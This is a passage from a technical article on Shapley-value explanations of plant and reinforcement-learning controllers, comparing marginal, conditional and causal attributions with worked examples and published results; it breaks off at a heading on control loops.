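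However, replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net regression gave results similar to the Lasso's conditional Shapley values. An Elastic Net spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, so its marginal Shapley values already divide the credit among them. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop.

In a plant, both purposes occur, sometimes in the same conversation. An operator who asks what in the process caused a controller move needs an answer such as "the reactor is hot". Conditional values can support that answer if the operator adds together the credit for the two thermometers. An instrument engineer who asks what would happen if a thermometer failed is asking about the controller's formula. Conditional values can't be used to answer that question, and marginal values are reliable for it only if the controller behaves regularly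 between the real states and the impossible ones. The drift figures in the table above came from running each controller once with a changed reading, not from either kind of Shapley value.

Conditional values also ignore the direction of cause and effect. If a high temperature makes the controller open a cooling valve, conditioning on the valve position changes the estimate of the temperature, just as conditioning on the temperature changes the estimate of the valve position. The variant in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) relies instead on a stated causal structure.

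### Estimating what the missing readings would have been

Even when conditional values suit the purpose, they can be hard to estimate. In the two-temperature plant, this only requires looking up the states where x1 is 2. Real readings have decimals, so usually no other stored state matches the present one exactly, even on a handful of sensors. If the only match is the state being explained, v(S) equals the present action for every coalition except the empty one, and the Shapley formula gives all inputs the same attribution. Each of the grinding machine's 22 inputs would get 1/22 of the total, whatever the controller did.

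Estimation methods therefore have to use states that match approximately, or assume a shape for the distribution. Aas and colleagues proposed several that fit into the KernelSHAP procedure. The simplest assumes that all the readings together follow a Gaussian distribution. The plant's records supply the averages μ and the covariances Σ. If S is the set of known readings and M the set of missing ones, the missing readings have the average

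μ_M + Σ_MS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

and the covariance Σ_MM − Σ_MS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SM. In words, a linear regression predicts the missing readings from the known ones, and the software adds random scatter of the right size. With two standardised readings, a correlation of 0.95 and x1 at 2, the draws for x2 centre on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Marginal sampling would centre them on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

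Few sets of plant readings are Gaussian. Flows can't be negative, and a plant that switches between two production rates has two clusters of states. A Gaussian copula corrects part of this. It maps each sensor's readings onto a bell curve by their rank in the records, applies the same formulas, and maps the results back. Each sensor keeps its own distribution, but the method still assumes that the dependence between sensors is Gaussian.

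Aas and colleagues' empirical method makes no such assumption. It uses the known readings to measure how far each stored state is from the present one, then takes the missing readings from the close states, giving closer ones more weight. The user or an automatic rule must choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls very slowly, all stored states count equally and the method is the same as KernelSHAP.

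The empirical method works well when few readings are known. When many are known, hardly any stored state is close to all of them, and the Gaussian method does better. Aas and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the empirical method for up to three known readings and the Gaussian method for more. They tested the methods on a model made of decision trees, trained on 2,000 observations of ten skewed, dependent inputs.

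| Method | Average error per attribution |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The combined method cut the error by more than 80%. TreeSHAP's result gives reason to doubt that it accounts for coupling, though some descriptions at the time suggested that it did. The errors are distances from the true conditional values, so the table shows how well each method estimates those values but not whether they are the right ones to use.

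In tests with three inputs, the Gaussian method was best for Gaussian data, while the empirical method was best when the data formed two clusters, as they would in a plant with two production rates. In the test with Gaussian data and a linear model, KernelSHAP was worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

### Learned estimators and their cost

Some later methods train a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, on the plant's records to produce realistic values for any set of missing readings. Others estimate v(S) directly, by training a regression model to predict the controller's action from the readings in S alone. This works because v(S) is the best guess of the action from those readings. Frye and colleagues developed one method of each kind.

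Regression has an advantage when a controller behaves strangely on sensor readings that the plant does not produce. It is fitted to recorded states and the actions the controller takes there, so the controller never receives an invented input. Methods that sample the missing readings still run the controller on artificial states, and if they estimate the distribution poorly, those states can again be impossible. An error of 0.1 in a sampled x1 changes controller R's action by 0.3, six times as much as it changes Q's.

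The most accurate way to estimate conditional Shapley values takes a lot of computation, because it fits a separate regression for every coalition of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ coalitions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces this computation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts new rows immediately, so it doesn't need retraining for each coalition.

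They compared methods on five public datasets. The dataset most like plant sensor data contains seven size and weight measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89. The correct attributions for real data are unknown, so they scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated v(S). Even a perfect estimate would leave a difference, because v(S) is based on only some of the readings, but a smaller difference means a better estimate of the conditional average.

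| Method | Squared gap | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, as in KernelSHAP | 8.68 | 1.4 minutes |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 3.7 minutes |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 15 minutes |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.18 | 2.6 hours |
| TabPFN, one regression per coalition | 1.14 | 0.6 minutes |

TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods on a CPU, so the times are only roughly comparable. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the independence assumption, and even the simple Gaussian method achieves it. The more complex methods gain little more on this dataset.

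Computing time rises quickly with the number of inputs. On a dataset with 14 inputs, TabPFN took about three days to explain 162 cases. The best earlier method took 35 days and was slightly more accurate. The grinding machine's 22 inputs have 256 times as many coalitions as 14 inputs, so an engineer would have to sample the coalitions and accept the extra error. Olsen and Christensen avoided problems that require sampling to measure the estimation error alone.

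TabPFN was also less accurate than tree-based regressions when the explained model was made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Olsen and Christensen attribute this to a mismatch between a smooth estimator and a model whose output jumps. Controllers with switching logic or hard valve limits have similar jumps. None of these datasets came from a controlled plant, where the records also depend on which controller was running.

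### Why near-duplicate sensors make the estimates unstable

Strong coupling is the reason to use conditional values, but it also makes them hard to estimate. The Gaussian formula requires the inverse of Σ_SS, the covariance matrix of the known readings. For two standardised readings with correlation r, the diagonal entries of that inverse are 1/(1 − r²), the factor by which coupling inflates the variance of regression coefficients. These entries are about 50 at a correlation of 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. If two readings are exact duplicates, the inverse does not exist, and the software has to drop one of them or add a small correction to the matrix.

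Suppose the missing reading is a pressure and the known readings come from two thermometers. The thermometer readings have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and the pressure has a correlation of 0.7 with each. A perfect regression would predict the pressure with a coefficient of about 0.35 on each thermometer. With 500 independent stored states, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.23, compared with 0.03 if the thermometers were uncorrelated. The coefficients might be 0.6 and 0.1 in one set of records, and 0.1 and 0.6 in the next.

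These errors cancel as long as the two thermometers agree, because the sum of the coefficients is accurate. They stop cancelling when one thermometer drifts away from the other, which is also when an operator is most likely to want an explanation. The estimated pressure, v(S) and the attributions then depend on how that sum happened to be split between the two coefficients.

The empirical method has trouble in the same case. It measures distance relative to the normal spread of the data, and two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99 normally differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. A drift of half a standard deviation is 3.5 times that. Hardly any stored states show a gap that large, and with the narrow bandwidth needed for strongly correlated sensors, nearly all the weight falls on the closest one.

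Standard error bars can conceal this instability. Gnasso derived confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole dataset and tested them on simulated Gaussian data, for which the method assumed the correct kind of distribution. For independent inputs, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. For an input correlated at 0.9 with another, they became less reliable as the amount of data grew.

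| Observations | Actual spread of the estimates | Standard error reported | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The estimates were right on average, but more data hardly reduced their spread, while the reported error almost halved. Gnasso attributes the mismatch to nearly singular conditioning, in which the known reading almost determines the missing one. Once correlations reach about 0.9, he suggests calculating the error differently or giving the whole group of correlated inputs a single importance score.

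## Which states count as normal when the controller shapes them?

Conditional Shapley values average a controller's actions over the states that occur in operation, so someone has to decide which states those are. Unlike census records or shellfish measurements, which exist whether or not anyone trains a model on them, a plant's records depend partly on its controller, because every valve movement changes the next readings. A different controller would have produced different records of the same plant.

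Reinforcement-learning researchers usually use the controller's steady-state distribution to decide which states count as normal. If a plant runs under one controller for a very long time, with its ordinary disturbances, the share of time it spends in each state may settle to a fixed value. Those fixed shares are the steady-state distribution. The two-temperature plant spends half its time in (0,0) and half in (2,2). Retuning the controller can change the shares even if the plant itself stays the same.

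### Good control empties the records

A single temperature is enough to show how large this effect can be. Let x be its deviation from the set-point in degrees, and suppose that each minute

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + noise,

where u is the controller's action and the noise has a variance of 1. Without control, a deviation shrinks by a tenth each minute. A simple controller sets u = −k·x, so the next deviation is (0.9 − k)x plus noise. In the steady state, the variance V is the same from one minute to the next, so V = (0.9 − k)²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(1 − (0.9 − k)²).

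| | No control (k = 0) | Good control (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x | 5.26 | 1.01 |
| A reading of 4, in standard deviations | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Frequency of readings of 4 or more | 1 in 25 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Readings from 3.5 to 4.5 in 100,000 minutes | about 3,900 | about 24 |
| Correlation between successive readings | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The middle three rows assume that the noise follows a bell curve. Ten weeks of records under good control contain only about 24 readings close to 4, but an operator is more likely to ask about a reading of 4 than a reading of 0. Good control therefore leaves little of the data we need to explain how the controller responds to a disturbance.

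The formula gives −3.2 as the controller's action when x is 4. But the records contain no evidence of what the plant's other sensors read at that point, and a conditional estimator needs that evidence to fill in missing readings.

The values in the last row of the table directly affect the attributions. Suppose the controller receives the current and previous readings, but its formula, u = −0.8x(t), uses only the current one. A disturbance has held the temperature at 4 for two minutes, so the action is −3.2. An engineer could estimate the conditional distribution from the controller's own records or from data from an earlier period without control.

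| Records used | Attribution of current reading | Attribution of previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good control (k = 0.8) | −3.04 | −0.16 |
| No control (k = 0) | −1.76 | −1.44 |

The controller and the state are the same in both rows. The previous reading, which the formula ignores, gets 5% of the credit with one set of records and 45% with the other. Marginal values would be −3.2 and 0 in both cases.

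In this example, feedback weakened the correlation between successive readings but created a perfect negative correlation between each reading and the action that followed it. If a controller takes its last reading and its last action as inputs, those two inputs are always in the ratio 1 to −0.8, and a longer record of the same controller will never show them varying independently.

### Explaining actions, results and forecasts

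Beechey, Smith and Şimşek made the steady-state distribution part of a general framework for explaining learned controllers in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and extended it in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). The framework separates three things that an explanation can explain: "behaviour", the action the controller takes; "outcome", the reward that follows, which the earlier paper calls performance; and "prediction", an estimate of return (future reward) made by the controller or an observer.

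These can be far apart, as in the one-temperature plant. Suppose the controller has k = 0.8 and the reading is 4, and the penalty is the sum of all later squared deviations beyond those the noise causes. The reading is the only input, so it gets the whole attribution.

| What is explained | Comparison | Attribution of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Action of −3.2 against an average action of 0 | −3.2 |
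| Outcome | Cost of 0.16 with the reading, 13.09 if the controller must act once without it | −12.9 |
| Prediction | Forecast cost of 0.16, against an average forecast of 0.01 | +0.15 |

The forecast is barely above average because the controller will correct the deviation within a minute. The outcome attribution is large because the controller needs the thermometer reading to make that correction. An engineer who applied SHAP to the return estimate might conclude that the thermometer hardly matters.

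Beechey and colleagues give a similar example from noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the return estimate is zero in every position and every square gets an attribution of zero, even when the player must block a winning move. The outcome attributions highlight the opponent's two squares, which show where to block. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to return estimates, including some on power grids and traffic lights. Beechey and colleagues argue that the resulting numbers describe neither the controller's behaviour nor its performance.

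When the action is continuous, such as a valve position, the framework explains behaviour using the conditional value function, with states drawn from the steady-state distribution. For controllers that choose among separate options, such as which pump to start, it averages the probability of choosing an option instead of the action. The justification is that conditional averages minimise squared error, a general property that Aas and colleagues had pointed out.

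Beechey and colleagues considered two other ways to define how a controller acts when readings are missing. One is to train a new controller on the remaining readings, but that training may not converge. The new controller would also solve a different problem, so it might act differently from the original, especially if the original was far from optimal. The other is to feed the network a special value that means "unknown", but a network that wasn't trained with this value won't necessarily treat it as unknown.

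Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's behaviour attributions average to zero over the steady-state distribution. In the two-temperature plant, for example, controller Q gives each thermometer an attribution of 0.5 at (2,2) and −0.5 at (0,0). An engineer who averages a month of signed attributions to find the most important sensor will therefore get about zero for every sensor, and should average the absolute values instead.

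### Is the response to an impossible state meaningful?

Marginal sampling can also draw on the steady-state distribution, but Beechey and colleagues object that it can produce combinations that match no valid state. A Shapley value measures how behaviour changes as readings become known, and they write that "querying a policy with an undefined state renders these changes uninterpretable". In a board game, such a state may be strictly undefined because the rules forbid it, but a failed thermometer could send a plant controller a pair of temperatures such as (2,0). The objection still holds for explanations of normal running.

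One reply is that giving an unused input zero credit is useful, as it was for controller P. An example from the 2025 paper illustrates the dispute. A self-driving vehicle passes two road signs on its way to a destination. The first points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows and ignores the distances. In the steady state it makes half its decisions at each sign, so its probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither input is known. Knowing either the arrow or the distance at the first sign raises this to 1, because each identifies the sign. The arrow and the unused distance therefore split the increase equally and get 0.25 each.

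Marginal sampling would create a sign that points right and shows 2 miles. The vehicle would still turn right at that sign, and the attributions would be 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. The marginal attributions are the useful ones for an engineer deciding which part of the sign must stay legible.

Beechey and colleagues reply that exact zeros matter little in practice, because learned networks use every input to some degree and true irrelevance is rare "except in contrived examples". This reply is weak for process plants, where fixed formulas with unused inputs are common. Even if a network gives an input only a tiny weight, conditional values could still attribute almost half the action to that input if it closely tracks an important one. Beechey and colleagues leave the choice to the user and say that adapting the framework to marginal sampling is straightforward.

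The paper defines the framework for continuous actions but includes no worked example with them. Beechey and colleagues explain that an example would require estimating the steady-state distribution and its conditional averages over continuous states, which they considered beyond the paper's scope. Explaining most plant controllers requires these estimates.

### Training networks to produce the explanation

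Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), trains two neural networks instead.

The first network estimates v(S) by regression, as one of Frye and colleagues' methods does. It is trained to predict the controller's action probabilities for a complete recorded state from a copy in which a marker value replaces some readings. The second network takes a complete state and produces all the attributions at once. It is trained to make the attributions in each coalition sum to a value close to v(S) − v(none), with coalitions sampled in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. A final correction spreads any remaining error evenly, so that the attributions sum to the required total. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the second network.

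They tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code from clues. In the smallest version, with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could calculate the exact answers. The average squared errors for the outcome explanation and the two estimates it relies on were all below 0.01. An average squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be noticeable beside attributions of 0.25, as in the road-sign example. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

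In separate tests on grids of different sizes, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs. In the largest version of Mastermind, which had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, little more than in versions with far fewer states. Nobody can calculate the exact attributions for a game this large, so these runs show that training converges but not that the attributions are correct.

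Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to do without the first network. Whenever training needs v(S), they use the controller's output at one recorded state, chosen at random from those that match the known readings. The errors of single draws average out, and in the small game the method halved training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(S). It works in Mastermind because many boards share the same clues. Plant readings rarely match exactly, so an engineer would need a model of the conditional distribution instead.

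### Records from another controller

After a retuning, most of a plant's records come from the old controller. Beechey and Şimşek studied the same problem using data that a game-playing agent had gathered while it was still learning. They weighted each recorded state by the probability that the final policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that actually took it. This reduced the error in the small Mastermind game, but fresh data from the final policy still gave better results. In a small gridworld, the error was larger with the weights than without them until the researchers rescaled the weights within each batch of data.

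These weights would often fail for plant controllers, which usually give one definite action for each state. In the one-temperature plant, the action is 0 without control and −0.8x with good control. These actions are equal only at x = 0, so every other record would get a weight of zero.

We could instead weight each record by how common its state is under the new controller compared with the old one. In the example, where both distributions are known, this works in only one direction. Records taken without control cover the whole range of states seen under good control, and none needs a weight above 2.3. In the other direction, a record at 4 would need about 600 times the weight of a record at 0, and ten weeks of good control provide only a couple of dozen such records. Data from a loosely controlled plant can therefore be reweighted to describe normal running under tight control, but the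 reverse fails because tight control produces too few records far from the target.

When a controller keeps learning during operation, its explanation has to be updated too. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent in the small Mastermind game. When they updated these networks once or twice per agent update, the error jumped whenever the agent improved suddenly. The error stayed fairly low when they used ten or fifty updates instead.

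### Marginal and conditional values inside a learning controller

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares marginal and conditional attributions on three simulated machines: a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. It uses an actor-critic method, which trains a controller (the actor) together with a return estimate (the critic). Both are represented with kernels, which compute an output from the current state's similarity to stored states. Kernels also make it possible to calculate the averages in the Shapley formula without sampling.

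The attributions explain the critic's return estimate, not the controller's action. Li and colleagues use them during training to give state variables with larger attributions more weight when the controller computes how similar two states are. In the abstract, they call the marginal version "on-manifold" and the conditional version "off-manifold", but their formulas show the reverse.

| Task | Return, marginal | Return, conditional | Training time, marginal | Training time, conditional |
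|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −139.8 ± 26.0 | −141.9 ± 26.8 | 610 s | 743 s |
| Two-legged walker | 279.2 ± 6.7 | 275.7 ± 13.4 | 1,265 s | 1,480 s |

The figures are average returns over ten training runs, and higher is better. The conditional version took longer and did no better. On the four-legged robot, all the kernel methods levelled off at about 950 to 980, while a standard neural-network method reached about 3,764. Using attributions at all made a large difference on the pendulum, where the same method without them scored −719.

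The pendulum is a good place to look for harm from impossible states. Its inputs are its angular velocity and the cosine and sine of its angle. The squares of the cosine and sine always sum to 1, but marginal sampling can combine a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, which no angle produces. The marginal version still learned as well as the conditional one, which suggests that the distortion did little damage to attributions used as rough weights for training. It doesn't show that the attributions were accurate, because Li and colleagues had no known correct attributions to compare them with.

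Marginal attributions often concentrated on a single variable, while conditional ones spread more evenly. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditional version captures the links between variables. But conditional values divide credit among coupled inputs regardless of what the critic has learned, so we would expect an even spread anyway.

They also tracked the attributions as training progressed. In the marginal version, angular velocity started in second place and ended in last. Their explanation is that the pendulum must first build up momentum and later only hold its angle. But the training data came from the current controller, so the states changed too. An untrained controller swings the pendulum through many angles and speeds, while a trained one keeps it nearly upright and still. The new ranking could reflect a change in the critic, the states, or both.

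### Start-ups, grade changes and new operating points

A steady-state distribution describes a plant that keeps running in the same way, but plants also start up, shut down and change grade (switch to a product with a different specification). Published work on Shapley explanations does not appear to have tested these cases directly. FastSVERL's guarantees do not fully cover them either, because Beechey and Şimşek prove that its networks can recover exact values only for states the policy visits.

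Rare operations also make up only a small share of the records. For example, a two-day start-up once a year accounts for about 0.5% of the year's data. When a coalition contains only readings that look the same during start-up and normal running, such as steam supply pressure, the values filled in for the missing readings come almost entirely from normal running. The resulting states are possible, but most are of little use for explaining a start-up.

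An engineer can choose background data from one phase or operating mode, and this choice changes the question the explanation answers. In the running example, suppose (0,0) is a low production rate and (2,2) a high one, and the plant has just moved to the high rate. The marginal attributions at (2,2) are then as follows.

| Background data | Q: x1 and x2 | S: x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates, equally often | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and −2 |
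| Low rate only | 1 and 1 | 6 and −4 |
| High rate only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With low-rate data as the background, the explanation shows why the action changed when the rate changed. With high-rate data, it would show why the action is unusual for the present rate, but here the action isn't unusual. Pooling data from both rates compares the action with an average of 1, which the controller never produces at either rate.

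Background data from the present mode, such as the steady-operation data that Pathak and colleagues used, also reduce the distortion in marginal values as long as the plant stays near its usual state, because SHAP then replaces each reading with a similar one. During a large disturbance, the present readings are far from all the background states, so combining the two can again produce impossible states.

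Conditional values have a different problem at a new operating point. If the records contain only the low rate, no stored state has x1 = 2, so v(x1) can be estimated only by extrapolating. Suppose instead that the records contain both (0,0) and (2,2), and a grade change then takes the plant to (4,3) because the new product loses more heat between the two thermometers. Controller Q sets its action to 3.5. To estimate v(S), an engineer could use the old records to fit either a straight line or a decision tree that predicts Q's action from the known reading. Both models fit those records perfectly.

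| Estimate based on | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | Attributions of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records, straight line | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 and 0.75 |
| Old records, decision tree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| All three states, equally often | 1.83 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.83 and 0.83 |

The line continues its slope beyond the data while the tree stays flat, so their predictions for the new state differ. The controller receives a real state and responds sensibly, but the conditional estimator has to extrapolate.

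Methods that sample the missing readings can reintroduce impossible states. In a model of the old grade, the thermometers match, so given x1 = 4 the method would fill in x2 = 4 and run the controller on (4,4), which occurs in neither grade. For Q this changes the action only from 3.5 to 4, but a network trained on data from both grades would have seen no examples of that state.

A simulator can supply the missing records if it models the new grade well. The engineer must then choose how often each disturbance, start-up and grade occurs in the simulated data, and conditional attributions depend on those frequencies. In the last row of the table, increasing the new grade's share from a third to half of all records raises v(none) from 1.83 to 2.25 and lowers both attributions from 0.83 to 0.63.

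## Do causal Shapley values work in plants with feedback and recycle?

Causal Shapley values use the direction of cause and effect, which conditional values ignore. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues introduced them in *Causal Shapley Values* for cases where the user knows which inputs influence which. This is often hard to know in a process plant because control loops and recycle streams make readings influence one another.

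### Setting a reading and observing it

Suppose a reactor's controller opens a cooling valve whenever the reactor gets hot. An engineer who finds the valve wide open in the records can infer that the reactor was hotter than usual. An engineer who opens the valve that far by hand makes the reactor cooler. The first engineer observed the valve position, and the second set it. Observing a quantity lets us infer something about both its causes and its effects, while setting it changes only its effects.

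The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x1 = 2) for setting x1 to 2. Causal Shapley values keep the usual Shapley formula and put this operation into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Here v(S) is the controller's average action if someone forced the quantities in S to their present values and the rest of the plant responded. The test-bench view of Janzing and colleagues, which leads to marginal values, assumes that the plant does not respond.

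A reading's contribution then has two parts. Its direct effect is the change in the average action when the reading takes its present value and the missing readings keep their previous distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change when the missing readings respond. Marginal values include only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both days almost identically, mainly by the temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, in different proportions for the two days. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because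 people usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in context, but they say user studies still have to confirm this preference. Season is also an easy case, because the weather can't change the date.

### Sorting the inputs into groups

Few engineers could draw a complete causal graph of a plant's sensors, so the method requires less detail. The user sorts the inputs into groups, where earlier groups may influence later ones but not the reverse. For each group with more than one input, the user also states whether the correlation that earlier groups don't explain comes from a common cause or from mutual influence.

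To calculate v(S), the software goes through the groups in causal order and draws the missing readings. In a common-cause group, it draws them from their distribution given the earlier groups, and ignores the known readings in the same group, because setting one effect of a common cause doesn't change the others. In a mutual-influence group, it also uses the known readings in the same group. It never uses known readings from later groups, because setting an effect doesn't change its cause. As a formula, the distribution of the missing readings is

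∏ P(missing in g | earlier groups) × ∏ P(missing in h | earlier groups, known in h),

where g runs over the common-cause groups and h over the mutual-influence groups. Every factor is an ordinary conditional distribution, so the estimation methods of Aas and colleagues also work here. If all inputs form one common-cause group, the result is the marginal Shapley value. If they form one mutual-influence group, it is the conditional Shapley value.

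The pseudocode in the supplement to *Causal Shapley Values* differs from this formula in one respect. It draws the missing readings of a common-cause group independently of one another. If three thermometers share a cause and only one reading is known, the values drawn for the other two could contradict each other. The formula requires drawing them jointly, which keeps them consistent.

*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that implements the method. The user supplies the order of the groups and specifies, for each group, whether there are common causes. The package calculates causal values only with methods that sample the missing readings and run the model on the result. It doesn't offer them with the regression methods, which never run a controller on an invented state.

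### Controller S under four causal assumptions

In the two-temperature plant, the two readings could be linked in any of four ways. For controller S, v(none) is 1 and v(both) is 2 in all four cases, but the values of v for each reading alone depend on which link is assumed.

| Assumed structure | v(x1) | v(x2) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 drives x2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
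| x2 drives x1 | 6.5 | 2 | 2.75 | −1.75 |
| Common cause | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −2 |
| Mutual influence | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If x1 drives x2, setting x1 to 2 brings x2 to 2 as well, so S runs only on (2,2) and v(x1) is 2. Setting x2 to 2 leaves x1 at 0 or 2 with equal probability, so S runs on (0,2) and (2,2), where it outputs 1 and 2, and v(x2) is 1.5. The attribution of x1 is ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (2 − 1.5) = 0.75. If x2 drives x1, setting x1 leaves x2 unchanged, so the software runs S on (2,0), where it outputs 11, and the large negative attribution returns.

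The engineer can't tell from the plant's records which row is right, because all four are consistent with (0,0) and (2,2) occurring equally often. They have to determine the direction of influence from the pipework or an experiment.

Impossible states remain in three of the four rows. They do no harm in the first row, but only because S happens to have an ordinary output at (0,2). Whenever the calculation sets a downstream reading while its cause is missing, it combines the current effect with a cause from some other time. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small example in which a model predicts a variable from an earlier cause X and a later effect Y. Observing Y = 1 gives an expected output of 0.889, because a high Y suggests a high X, but setting Y = 1 gives 0.75, because X keeps its usual distribution.

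Using the correct causal direction does help with controller P, which reads only x1. If x1 drives x2, the causal attributions for P are 1 and 0, so the thermometer that P doesn't read gets no credit, whereas conditional values gave it half. If x2 drives x1, the attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. The second thermometer gets credit because the temperature it measures affects the one that P reads. That is a fair answer to a question about the process, but it would still mislead a technician deciding which instrument to disconnect.

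Splitting an attribution into direct and indirect parts can reintroduce the distortion even when the total looks reasonable. If x1 drives x2, x1's total attribution is 0.75 for both controllers Q and S. The direct and indirect parts are 0.5 and 0.25 for Q, but 3 and −2.25 for S, because calculating the direct part requires holding x1 at 2 while x2 keeps its old distribution, which includes 0.

### Counting only the orders in which causes come first

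Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. They kept the conditional value function but averaged only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The attributions still add up to the same total.

If x1 comes first in the two-temperature plant, only one order remains. Knowing x1 raises the average action from 1 to 2, and x2 then adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. This calculation uses only (0,0) and (2,2), so it gives the same result for P, Q, R and S. If x2 comes first, the attributions are 0 and 1 for all four controllers, including P, which doesn't read x2.

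An asymmetric Shapley value credits a root cause with everything we can predict from it, and credits later readings only with what they add to the prediction. Frye, Rowat and Feige tried this on a network that predicts income from census records. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later inputs. In a plant, the weather and the fresh feed could also come first, as long as no recycle stream changes the feed.

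The user needs to know only a few of the causes, and dropping some orderings of the inputs reduces computation. In a bicycle example with seven inputs in three groups, Jullum and colleagues needed 20 of the 128 coalitions.

However, a mistaken or irrelevant arrow can change asymmetric values abruptly. Suppose a controller opens a valve when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. When the valve is open, each switch gets an attribution of 0.25. If the user adds an arrow from the first switch to the second with a strength of zero, the causal values stay at 0.25 each, but the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 0.5, although the switches and the controller haven't changed. *Causal Shapley Values* gives this example and recommends asymmetric values mainly where events follow a clear order in time. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal relationships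 would negate the benefit of their method, and want a domain expert to check the relationships.

### A robot arm and a lever

Remman and colleagues compared causal values with KernelSHAP on a small physical robot arm that moves a lever. The arm has to bring the lever from a random starting angle to within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of a random target angle. They trained a neural network to do this in two simulators, then ran it on the real arm. The network has four outputs, which move the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints and open or close the gripper. The researchers sorted its eight inputs into four groups.

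| Position in the causal order | Inputs |
|---|---|
| First | Target angle of the lever |
| Second | Three joint angles |
| Third | Gripper opening, horizontal and vertical distance from gripper to lever |
| Fourth | Current angle of the lever |

They assumed that the variables within each group influence each other and have no common causes. They explained three events from two of their fifteen test episodes and used the other thirteen episodes as background data.

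In the first event, the arm pushes the lever with its gripper closed. Both methods gave the gripper opening the least credit for the joint movements. KernelSHAP gave more credit to the two distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. In the second event, the gripper takes hold of the lever. The pattern was the same with some exceptions, such as a wrist movement for which KernelSHAP gave one joint angle more credit than causal SHAP did. The two methods differed most in the third event, in which the arm pulls the lever. The two distances received more than half of KernelSHAP's total credit for three of the four outputs.

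Remman and colleagues consider the causal result closer to human intuition, because the network moves the joints and it's difficult to control something without knowing where it is. They had no known right answer to compare with. The assumed order also makes this result likely whatever the network learned, because it moves credit from later groups to earlier ones wherever the two are correlated. If the distances had come first, they would probably have gained credit at the expense of the joint angles they are correlated with.

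The grasping event suggests that the order can also take too much credit away from an input. Causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest credit of all eight inputs, although the network presumably needs that angle to grasp the lever. Remman and colleagues call this curious and think that the method passed some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order.

The software also required two workarounds. Every input needed a place in the order, including the target angle, which Remman and colleagues regarded as unconnected to the others. They put it first so that other inputs' indirect effects couldn't pass through it. The software couldn't represent two inputs that affect a third without affecting each other, so they had to assume that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true.

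Both methods gave the target angle about the same credit, which Remman and colleagues took as a sign that the software had correctly found no indirect effect. But the target is connected to the other inputs through the controller. The network moves the joints to bring the lever to the target, so the lever's angle nearly equals the target angle by the end of a successful episode. The lever's current angle also affects the next joint movement. The causal order is reasonable for a single instant, but over a few seconds the causal influences form a loop.

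### Control loops and recycle streams

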